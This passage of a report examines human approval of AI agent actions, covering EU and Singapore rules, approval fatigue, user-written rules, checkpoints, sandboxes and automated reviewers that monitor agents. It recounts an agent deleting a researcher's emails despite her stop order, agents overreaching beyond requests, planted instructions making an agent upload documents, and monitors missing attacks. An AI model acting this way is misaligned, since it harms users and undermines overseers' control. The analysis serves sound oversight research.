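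Together, these rules cover fairly well the overseer's understanding, authority and ability to stop the system, but neither article mentions time. Suppose an employer appoints a trained manager who can reject any of the system's rankings, and gives that manager 400 applications to check in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to effective oversight with the necessary support.

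The AI Act's treatment of automation bias is weaker still, because it requires awareness of the bias, and knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to report approving actions without close review. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. An overseer's workload, for example, is mostly up to the employer, not the provider. The paper also predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

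Companies may treat oversight as paperwork. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when teams need to document who oversees a system, they point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has the authority to refuse a request, but not whether that person has ever looked at one closely.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A second person helps less if both tend to overlook the same errors, as the testers and the automated reviewer did in Anthropic's experiment.

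These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

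### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for organisations that use agents. The framework recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people who oversee agents continuously are prone to alert fatigue and automation bias.

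IMDA advises organisations to audit their overseers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. A very short response time is more informative, because someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. A long response time doesn't show that the overseer read the command, since they may have been doing something else.

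To help people understand requests, IMDA recommends keeping them short and clear, without long logs, while making the risk plain. Making the risk plain matters more than brevity, because volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did worst with the shortest prompts. A company that only shortened its prompts could make oversight worse.

One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent that explains complex commands in plain language, made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. In the example, the user reads that a command will make a compressed backup of a database and leave the original unchanged. This helps someone who can't read shell commands, but that person is then approving the explanation and can't tell whether it matches the command.

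IMDA suggests that organisations could require a written justification for high-risk actions. The doctors at Leuven had to type a reason to override the most serious drug alerts, and they still overrode most of them, though most of those overrides were sound.

IMDA also recommends denying agents permission by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. This protects against harm while nobody is watching, but it also leaves work unfinished, which gives the agent's owner a reason to loosen the rules.

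Few plans include an advance check of whether the overseer's job is feasible. Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, did one before it let an agent handle internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect of users

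Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code makes the user responsible for "reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." The same page lists measures against prompt fatigue, such as saving rules for safe commands that people use often. These measures reduce the number of prompts, but the user still has to notice and understand the ones that remain.

A careless approval can change files well outside the project. In Manual mode, Claude Code's file tools ask before they read or write outside the project's folder. Anthropic explains that this boundary is a permission prompt, so a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. To restrict such commands through the operating system, the user must turn on sandboxing.

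Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team accounts since 14 August 2026, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). As a result, the duty to review now covers fewer requests.

OpenAI relies less on individual attention when its own staff use Codex. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that administrators control and employees can't override. They keep Codex in a sandbox, which rules out the Full Access mode that Trębacz and colleagues found some staff using. They also block some internet addresses and require approval for unfamiliar ones. An employee can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Approval for a session is less risky than a saved rule that applies to every later session.

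An automated reviewer handles some requests to act outside the sandbox, so employees have fewer to answer. OpenAI also logs prompts, approval decisions and results. If a security tool raises an alert, an AI system reviews the logs and sends its analysis to the security team. The analysis can show what went wrong, but often only after the action has run.

The following table compares the four approaches. "Left to the person" means that the condition depends mainly on whoever answers the request.

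| Condition | EU AI Act | IMDA's framework | Claude Code in Manual mode | Codex at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On and enforced | Partly: an overseer, but no set check | Recommended | Partly: users can turn prompts off | Secured by administrators |
| Noticed | Left to the person, who must be enabled to stay aware of bias | Partly: audits | Left to the person | Left to the person |
| Understood | Training and interpretable output required | Expertise and clear requests recommended | Partly: short description | Left to the person |
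| Time and authority | Authority required, time not mentioned | Partly: approval only at chosen points | Authority only | Partly: fewer requests |
| Early enough to stop harm | Stop button required | Approval before irreversible actions recommended | Prompt comes first, but one approval can reach far | Prompt comes first, and the sandbox limits other actions |

OpenAI's approach depends least on employees paying attention, because the sandbox still works when they don't. It also requires administrators and a security team. A freelance programmer can turn on a sandbox too, but nobody will stop them from turning it off again when they're busy.

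### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

She had noticed the problem, understood it and wanted to refuse, but she lacked a check enforced by software. Her instruction was text for the language model to interpret, so the model could delete without waiting for her answer. By contrast, when Claude Code shows a permission prompt, the program around the model holds the command back until the user answers.

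Her order to stop had the same weakness because it was another message to the model. A dependable stop button would instead cut off the program that carries out the model's actions. Even that would not restore messages the agent had already permanently deleted.

In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because instructions in a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". For email, the simplest such control would be an account that lets the agent read messages but not delete them.

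IMDA also recommends trying forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions work. This test is much more informative about a software control than about an instruction. An agent told to ask for confirmation may ask ten times and not the eleventh, but an account without permission to delete can't delete anything unless someone changes the permission.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

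In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing current agents undermines the abilities people need to supervise them.

They first argue that users of an agent have to pursue their own goals while judging plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them. Repeated approvals wear down users' attention. Over time, users also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators get the least practice for the rare moments when they are needed most.

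The paper then describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using signals of human approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, and developers count those approvals as successes, models could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then check those summaries even less carefully.

The evidence is strongest for fading attention, which also showed up among Anthropic's testers as their sessions went on. The evidence for lost skills is weaker, and some of it comes from people's own reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who knew Python better caught more faults, so losing that knowledge would matter, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Their study had only 36 participants and could easily have missed a gradual decline. The feedback loop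 is a prediction, and the paper doesn't document a case of it.

Mitchell and colleagues say that responsibility for oversight falls almost entirely on users, while the tools they would need for it are "virtually absent". Their proposals include planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses several could take a break, change tasks or receive more training. Canaries measure whether people notice errors, which an override rate can't do. The paper acknowledges that they are also a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge reviewers' performance instead of offering breaks or training.

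One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't prove that people won't adapt. Adaptation could also make oversight worse, because users may adapt by learning to approve prompts quickly.

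### Oversight may move instead of disappearing

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They accept that as tasks get longer, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". They recommend asking for human decisions at selected points instead, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is.

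They also report that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, have both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. An overseer who copes with ordinary prompts could still fail when an attacker exploits their habits.

Bengio and colleagues conclude from Anthropic's usage data that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". In that data, experienced users approved fewer actions by hand but interrupted more often. Anthropic's agents also stopped to check with the user more often on more complex tasks, so some of the initiative for oversight moved from the user to the agent.

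This view is most convincing for plans. Users see a plan before the agent has done anything, have fewer plans than commands to review, and can judge whether a plan fits their goal. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests. But a plan omits many of the commands the agent will run, and some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the plan accurately described what the agent would do.

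Interrupting an agent requires more of the user than answering its requests, because the user has to notice a problem without being asked about it. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Even an attentive user needs a working way to interrupt the agent, which the researcher whose emails were disappearing didn't have.

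Checking finished work gives people the most time, but it can't stop a payment or message that has already gone out. It suits code better because programmers can often restore an earlier version, but many users who publicly reported damaged files couldn't fully recover them. People can therefore review work afterward instead of approving it first if it can be undone, but irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.

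Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. That is sensible if someone measures reliability independently. But if the measure is how often users approve the agent's requests, an agent could gain more freedom because users approved its requests without reading them.

### Who is responsible for an unread approval?

Suppose an employee approves a command without reading it, and the command deletes customer records. Anthropic's documentation makes the employee responsible for reviewing the command. The EU's rules, where they apply, place duties on the provider and the employer instead. IMDA wants organisations to divide responsibility among their teams in advance and to set out obligations with outside suppliers by contract.

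In a case study for IMDA, the consulting firm PwC's Singapore office divides responsibility for oversight between two roles. Staff who use its report-drafting agents must check each draft before relying on it, and a separate "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring suitable human oversight. If a reviewer missed an error because they had 50 drafts to check that morning, the owner would have to answer for the workload.

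People who use agents at home have less protection. VDE, a German engineering association, quotes the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity", so nobody has a deployer's duty to train or support these users. The Act's duties also don't determine who must pay for damage caused by an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures as "still nascent".

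There are good reasons to hold the user at least partly responsible. The user chose the tool, often knows more than the developer about what is at stake, and could have said no. If users faced no consequences for careless approvals, they would have even less reason to read what they approve.

Developers can foresee that users will approve actions without reading them. Anthropic has written that many users were probably clicking through reflexively. A company that knows this and still relies on user approval has chosen a weak safeguard, and it may be able to replace that safeguard more easily than millions of users can become more attentive. Blaming users could also reduce the pressure to fix the design, much as Baysari fears that hospitals leave clinicians to sort out an excess of alerts and blame them when they miss one.

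Yan's experiment shows what a simple rule about clicks would lead to. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that had written standing rules beforehand about what the agent could do, 148 overreach actions went through. Participants had approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under the participants' own rules.

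If users were responsible for whatever they permitted, participants would be responsible for all 148 and the agent's developer for none, even though the agent started every one without being asked. It would be fairer to ask which of the five conditions was not met and who could have met it. An employer is better placed than an employee to provide enough time, and a developer is better placed to make a prompt clear. A user who ignores one clear warning before deleting a database has much less excuse.

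Investigators could apply that standard only if they knew the circumstances in which the user approved the request. A log entry that records "approved" doesn't show whether the prompt explained the danger, how long it was on screen, or how many requests the user had already received that day.

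## How often should an agent ask, and about what?

An agent should probably ask only about actions that are hard to undo or that reach outside its workspace. The case for asking less often is stronger than the case for any particular way of choosing what to ask about. Sandboxes remove the most prompts, and prompts that explain an action's consequences seem to help people judge it, but none of the trials described below tested the two together.

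### A reviewer who tires after 25 prompts

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention runs down as prompts accumulate. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* prompts. Each prompt after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it settles at 20%. For the *n*th prompt, the catch rate is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

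If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every danger up to prompt 25, half at prompt 50, and a fifth from prompt 65 onwards. Over 100 prompts, the catch rates add up to 25 for the first 25 prompts, 23.6 for the next 40 and 7 for the last 35, so the average catch rate is 55.6%.

Now suppose the agent asks about only 25 of the 100 actions and runs the other 75 unchecked. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the 25 and none among the rest. Asking 25 times therefore catches more dangerous actions than asking 100 times if the 25 prompts include more than 55.6% of them. If ten of the 100 actions were dangerous, the prompts would need to include at least six.

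The same calculation works for other numbers of prompts:

| Prompts shown, out of 100 | Average catch rate | Share of dangers they must include to beat asking about everything |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% |
| 75 | 67% | 82% |
| 100 | 55.6% | – |

Choosing 50 actions at random would include about half of the dangerous ones, so a system that picks 50 only has to be moderately better than chance, but one that picks 25 has to be more than twice as good.

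Asking more can do harm in this model because prompts about harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention and can't catch anything. The reviewer is then worse at judging any dangerous action that comes later.

### What the simulation found

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases. An automated scorer rated each action's risk, and the simulated agent asked about those above a threshold. With *C* at 25, asking about everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through, the best result at any threshold. Asking about everything was also worse than asking about only some actions when *C* was 10 or 50. A reviewer with more capacity should get more prompts, and with *C* at 50 the best result came from asking about the riskiest 72% of actions.

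These figures come from a simulation that assumes a curve for how reviewers tire. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from that assumption, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The 125 actions were also unusual because 83 of them counted as dangerous. If those 83 had been spread evenly through the list, about 52% of them would get through under the formula when the agent asks about everything. The reported figure is 57%, so the dangerous actions probably tended to come late, when the simulated reviewer was most tired. That ordering makes asking less look better than it otherwise would.

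The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose dangerous actions were spread evenly over 100 prompts, and people caught 17% of them in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50. They would catch 11% overall. If the agent instead asked about only 50 actions, including every dangerous one, they would catch 17%. Asking less would help, but people would still miss about five in six dangerous actions.

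The model also leaves out an effect that favours asking less. Its reviewer tires at the same rate whether most prompts are harmless or dangerous. Participants in the Berlin alarm experiments responded far more often when more of the alarms were real, so people might also take prompts more seriously if an agent stopped asking about routine actions. On the other hand, the simulated reviewer can't recover by taking a break, as a real one can.

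Choosing the riskiest actions also requires agreement on what is risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, while the cautious one labeled only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than these did. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much risk the user takes, which is a good reason to let users set it.

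### Letting users write the rules

Yan's experiment with 113 people tested that idea. In the simulated day they supervised, the agent handled email, a trip to the airport and some evening tasks. The day's goals required 11 of its 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach. Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approve each action.** The 34 people in this group answered a prompt for all 18 actions.
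- **Automated review.** A language model had assessed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the 44 people in this group, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **User-written rules.** Before the day began, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

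People asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% under automated review and 40% under user-written rules. After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. After Yan's correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between user-written rules and automated review could be due to chance.

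The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 of them (67%). The other two groups approved 40% and 46% of such prompts. The people who had written rules were the most willing to approve every one of the seven actions:

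| Overreach action | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
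| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Who saw the prompts explains part of this pattern. People who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt about private messages, so those who did get one were probably more relaxed about privacy. But a gap remains when everyone in the group is counted. Seventeen people approved reading private messages and two more had a rule that allowed it, so it went ahead for 19 of the 35 (54%). Among people who were asked to approve each action, it went ahead for 35%.

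Yan can't tell why people who wrote rules approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. They often approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. In 56 cases, a participant had ruled out an action before the task but then written an "ask" rule that covered it, and in 24 of those they approved the action when prompted. People who wrote rules felt no less in control than the other groups.

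The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. With rules, participants took about 129 seconds, including the time spent writing them, compared with 142 seconds when approving each action. This difference could be due to chance. The time saved might become worthwhile over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

The experiment shows that "ask" is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't test fatigue, since even 18 prompts are fewer than the 25 that Turan's reviewer can handle before tiring. Overreach also isn't always harmful, and some participants may have been glad to have travel insurance. Yan recruited more people for the rules group after random assignment ended, though the original random sample gave a similar result.

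Firmer or narrower rules might work better. For example, a rule could let the agent write freely to one colleague but require it to ask before writing to anyone new. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after a user has approved the same kind of action several times. That would reduce prompts, but it could also make careless approvals permanent, the danger Salerno and colleagues warned about. Another suggestion is that the agent start a short countdown before a reversible action and go ahead unless the user cancels. The experiment tested neither idea.

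Even a "never" rule can fail if the software that applies it makes mistakes. In a separate test, a language model sorted agents' tools into categories based on their descriptions, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### Approving a plan

An agent can ask for approval once, by showing a plan before it starts. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, so they seem to pay attention to the plans. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one action.

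*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both the benefit and this limit. Its 248 participants did six everyday tasks, such as making a credit card payment or booking a flight, with a simulated agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent during each step, some could do both, and some neither.

Editing helped with one badly flawed plan. The agent had put two actions into a single step and then carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing made three good plans worse. They started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants edited them. In one of these tasks, the share of correct results fell from about 90% to about 80%.

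In another task, the plan was correct but the agent then chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake that more care over the plan would not have prevented. Participants who could step in during the work got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't.

Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were no better at telling which plans to trust. The trial used an agent that was weak by current standards, so its flawed plans are little evidence of how often today's agents plan badly. The finding that people spoil good plans may matter more as plans improve. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers revise plans to steer an agent away from mistakes they expect, but most of the trial's participants lacked the experience to do that. The trial also didn't include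 a dangerous plan, so it can't show whether people would refuse one.

### Checkpoints within a task

An agent can stop at a few points to ask whether its work so far is right, a middle option between having the user approve a plan and having them approve every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to put those points so that the user spends as little time as possible.

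Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps and gets each one right 90% of the time. It will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A user who checks only at the end will usually find something wrong, and must then find the first error, correct it and wait while the agent repeats every step after it. If the user also checks after step five, there is a 59% chance that the first five steps are all correct. If they aren't, the user has only those five to search, and the agent has fewer steps to repeat.

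Each extra check takes time, though. The method estimates the time for checking, searching, correcting and repeating, and weights these times by the chance of an error at each step. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the least expected time.

In a trial with 48 people, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent's error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints, and most said the interruptions didn't disrupt their work.

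The trial compared checkpoints only with checking at the end, so it doesn't show whether checkpoints are better than approving each action. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, which gave participants good reason to check carefully. The agent was simulated, with a success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step.

The biggest gap is that Zhou and colleagues counted only time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish ten steps without error about 90% of the time, so a method that minimises time would rarely interrupt the user. That makes sense if a mistake means redoing some image editing, but repeating the step won't fix a payment to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems, but didn't test them.

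*Batch review* is a similar option for work that users can undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes an agent that finishes one logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so the user can judge related actions side by side. This removes many prompts, but the user has to find faults without being told where to look. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of the silent faults they faced in finished code.

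### Prompts that state the consequence

Better prompts can help however many there are. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved less than half as many unsafe actions when the prompt was organised around the consequence as when it gave only a short description. The consequence prompt repeated the user's original instruction word for word and showed the exact action beside the history of the file involved. A plain statement then connected the two, for example that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement linked to the recorded events behind it, but the user still had to judge whether the action broke the instruction.

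These prompts take users about twice as long to answer. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with these prompts, the same number as with a full log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The developer also has to build software that tracks where each file's contents came from and recognises when an action would break the user's instructions. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. If it misses one, the prompt can't warn the user about it, and a reassuring summary might make the user less careful than no summary would. Nobody in the study saw a wrong summary, so the size of that risk is unknown. It is also unclear how carefully people would read these prompts after a hundred harmless ones.

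If software can recognise a violation well enough to describe it, it can also block the action without asking. When Hossain and colleagues did this with two small language models, the number of runs with unsafe actions fell from 110 to 13 out of 240, and the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. They suggest asking the user only when the monitor lacks the evidence to decide, which is sensible as long as the prompt explains what is missing.

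### Clearer records of what the agent did

Most agents also keep a record of their steps, which users can read during or after a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of these records, each with 12 people and an agent that works in a web browser.

In the first study, participants found the record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. One participant relied on an incorrect log entry and believed the agent had added three items to a food order, when it had added only two.

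The researchers then tried several kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the agent's process, partly because a sensible-looking process persuaded them that the answer was right. A summary that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did best, so the researchers built a new interface around it.

People found errors faster with the new interface, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a clearer record could make users more confident in the agent's mistakes without helping them catch more of them.

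A more selective record would point to the few decisions that most need checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stops requiring an exact match when it scores answers and starts accepting a similar meaning. The program still runs and its tests still pass, but the results now mean something different. The paper's method groups the evidence about each decision, and a language model then picks out the decisions a user should verify.

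The method improved results for most of the eight language models Sun and colleagues tested. But on real sessions in which a user had later objected to a decision, the best model scored only about 0.52 out of 1 for identifying that decision. Sun and colleagues also tried the method on five real research tasks, but they didn't run a controlled trial to see whether it helps users make better decisions.

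### Sandboxes that make most prompts unnecessary

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes this as setting boundaries in advance instead of asking about each command. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace, but has no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if the user isn't paying attention.

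According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. A programmer who would have seen 100 prompts would see 16, which is below the 25 that Turan's reviewer can handle before tiring. The main weakness of a system that simply picks fewer actions to ask about is that it can run a dangerous action without asking, and the action then has its full effect. In a sandbox, the action would still run, but it couldn't touch files or websites outside the boundary.

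The sandbox's boundary has to fit the work, or users may turn the sandbox off. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who face too many routine requests to "fix the boundary first". They can give the agent access to one more folder, or save a narrow allow rule for a command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. *Auto-review* warns against rules as broad as `python`.

A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from ruining the project it is editing, so the user still needs backups or an earlier version. In Claude Code, a tired user can also approve running a command outside the sandbox. The sandbox itself may have gaps. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, could contact only approved internet addresses. One of them was Anthropic's own service, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to someone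 else's account on that service. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

Cowork has a stricter boundary because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. Users can let the agent read a folder, change it, or change it without deleting anything. The last option replaces every prompt about deleting files in that folder with a single decision that most people can understand. A drawback of the stricter boundary is that a company's security software can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine.

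### What is left to ask about

Some actions, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or publishing a post, are meant to have effects outside the sandbox. Sandboxing can't make them safe, so it makes sense to use the remaining prompts for them. Companies have begun to sort actions this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that OpenAI's browser agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service can hand an action back to the user, who can change its details before it runs.

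Fewer prompts would make it practical to use better ones. The consequence prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically took 33 seconds each. At that rate, 100 decisions would take 55 minutes and 16 would take about nine. Programmers would probably gain the most from fewer, better prompts, because much of a coding agent's work stays inside one project. An agent that handles email and purchases crosses the boundary far more often, so its users would still face many prompts.

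It is also unclear whether people would read the remaining prompts more carefully or keep clicking yes out of habit. Anthropic reports how many prompts the sandbox removed, but not how many dangerous requests its users then caught. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with false prompts in sessions with and without a sandbox.

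## Can an automated reviewer take over from the user?

An automated reviewer can take over most routine approvals, and it probably catches more dangerous actions than users who have stopped reading approval prompts. It still misses some, so it is a poor substitute for a careful person when an action can't be undone. The two main systems are auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex.

### How auto mode works

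Claude Code applies the user's saved rules first. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, which programmers can usually undo. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and requests to websites. Claude Code still asks the user about some actions, such as those covered by a saved rule that always requires a prompt.

In Anthropic's spring 2026 version, the reviewer was a model that worked in up to two stages. It first gave only a quick yes or no, erring on the side of blocking. If it flagged an action, it went over the same information again and reasoned about it before deciding.

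The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. As a result, if the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

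When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves a prompt. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on without it.

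Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to upload code to a shared repository. But that message can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Three interruptions in 10,000 actions

Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues use as an illustration, few of those requests reached the user:

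| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, the agent stopped for the user three times instead of 720. These figures don't show how safe the system is, because nobody has reported how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

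OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands. It can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. When Anthropic gave its own reviewer this kind of material, the reviewer did worse at catching overreach.

After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. According to OpenAI, Codex also stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews.

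### What the error rates measure

Both companies have published error rates, but they used different test sets:

| Reviewer | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, spring 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Auto mode, spring 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode, spring 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
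| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that OpenAI users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | Caught 90.3% |

These results can't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI generated its overreach cases and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. Real cases are more convincing, but there were only 52, so the 17% is about nine missed actions and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's set also includes only overreach that somebody noticed, either by refusing the action or by flagging it afterwards.

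Anthropic could have caught more overreach by using only the quick first check, which missed 6.6% of the real cases. But that check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid holding up the agent, whereas designers of alarms usually accept many false alarms to avoid a miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer might take that as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

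Most refusals are probably unnecessary. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer with the spring error rates would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so only one refusal in six would be justified. People often start ignoring alerts that are right this rarely. In auto mode, though, the agent handles most refusals itself, and after a wrong one it usually only has to try again. Automated review can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a system that passes each one to a person.

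### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the improved reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

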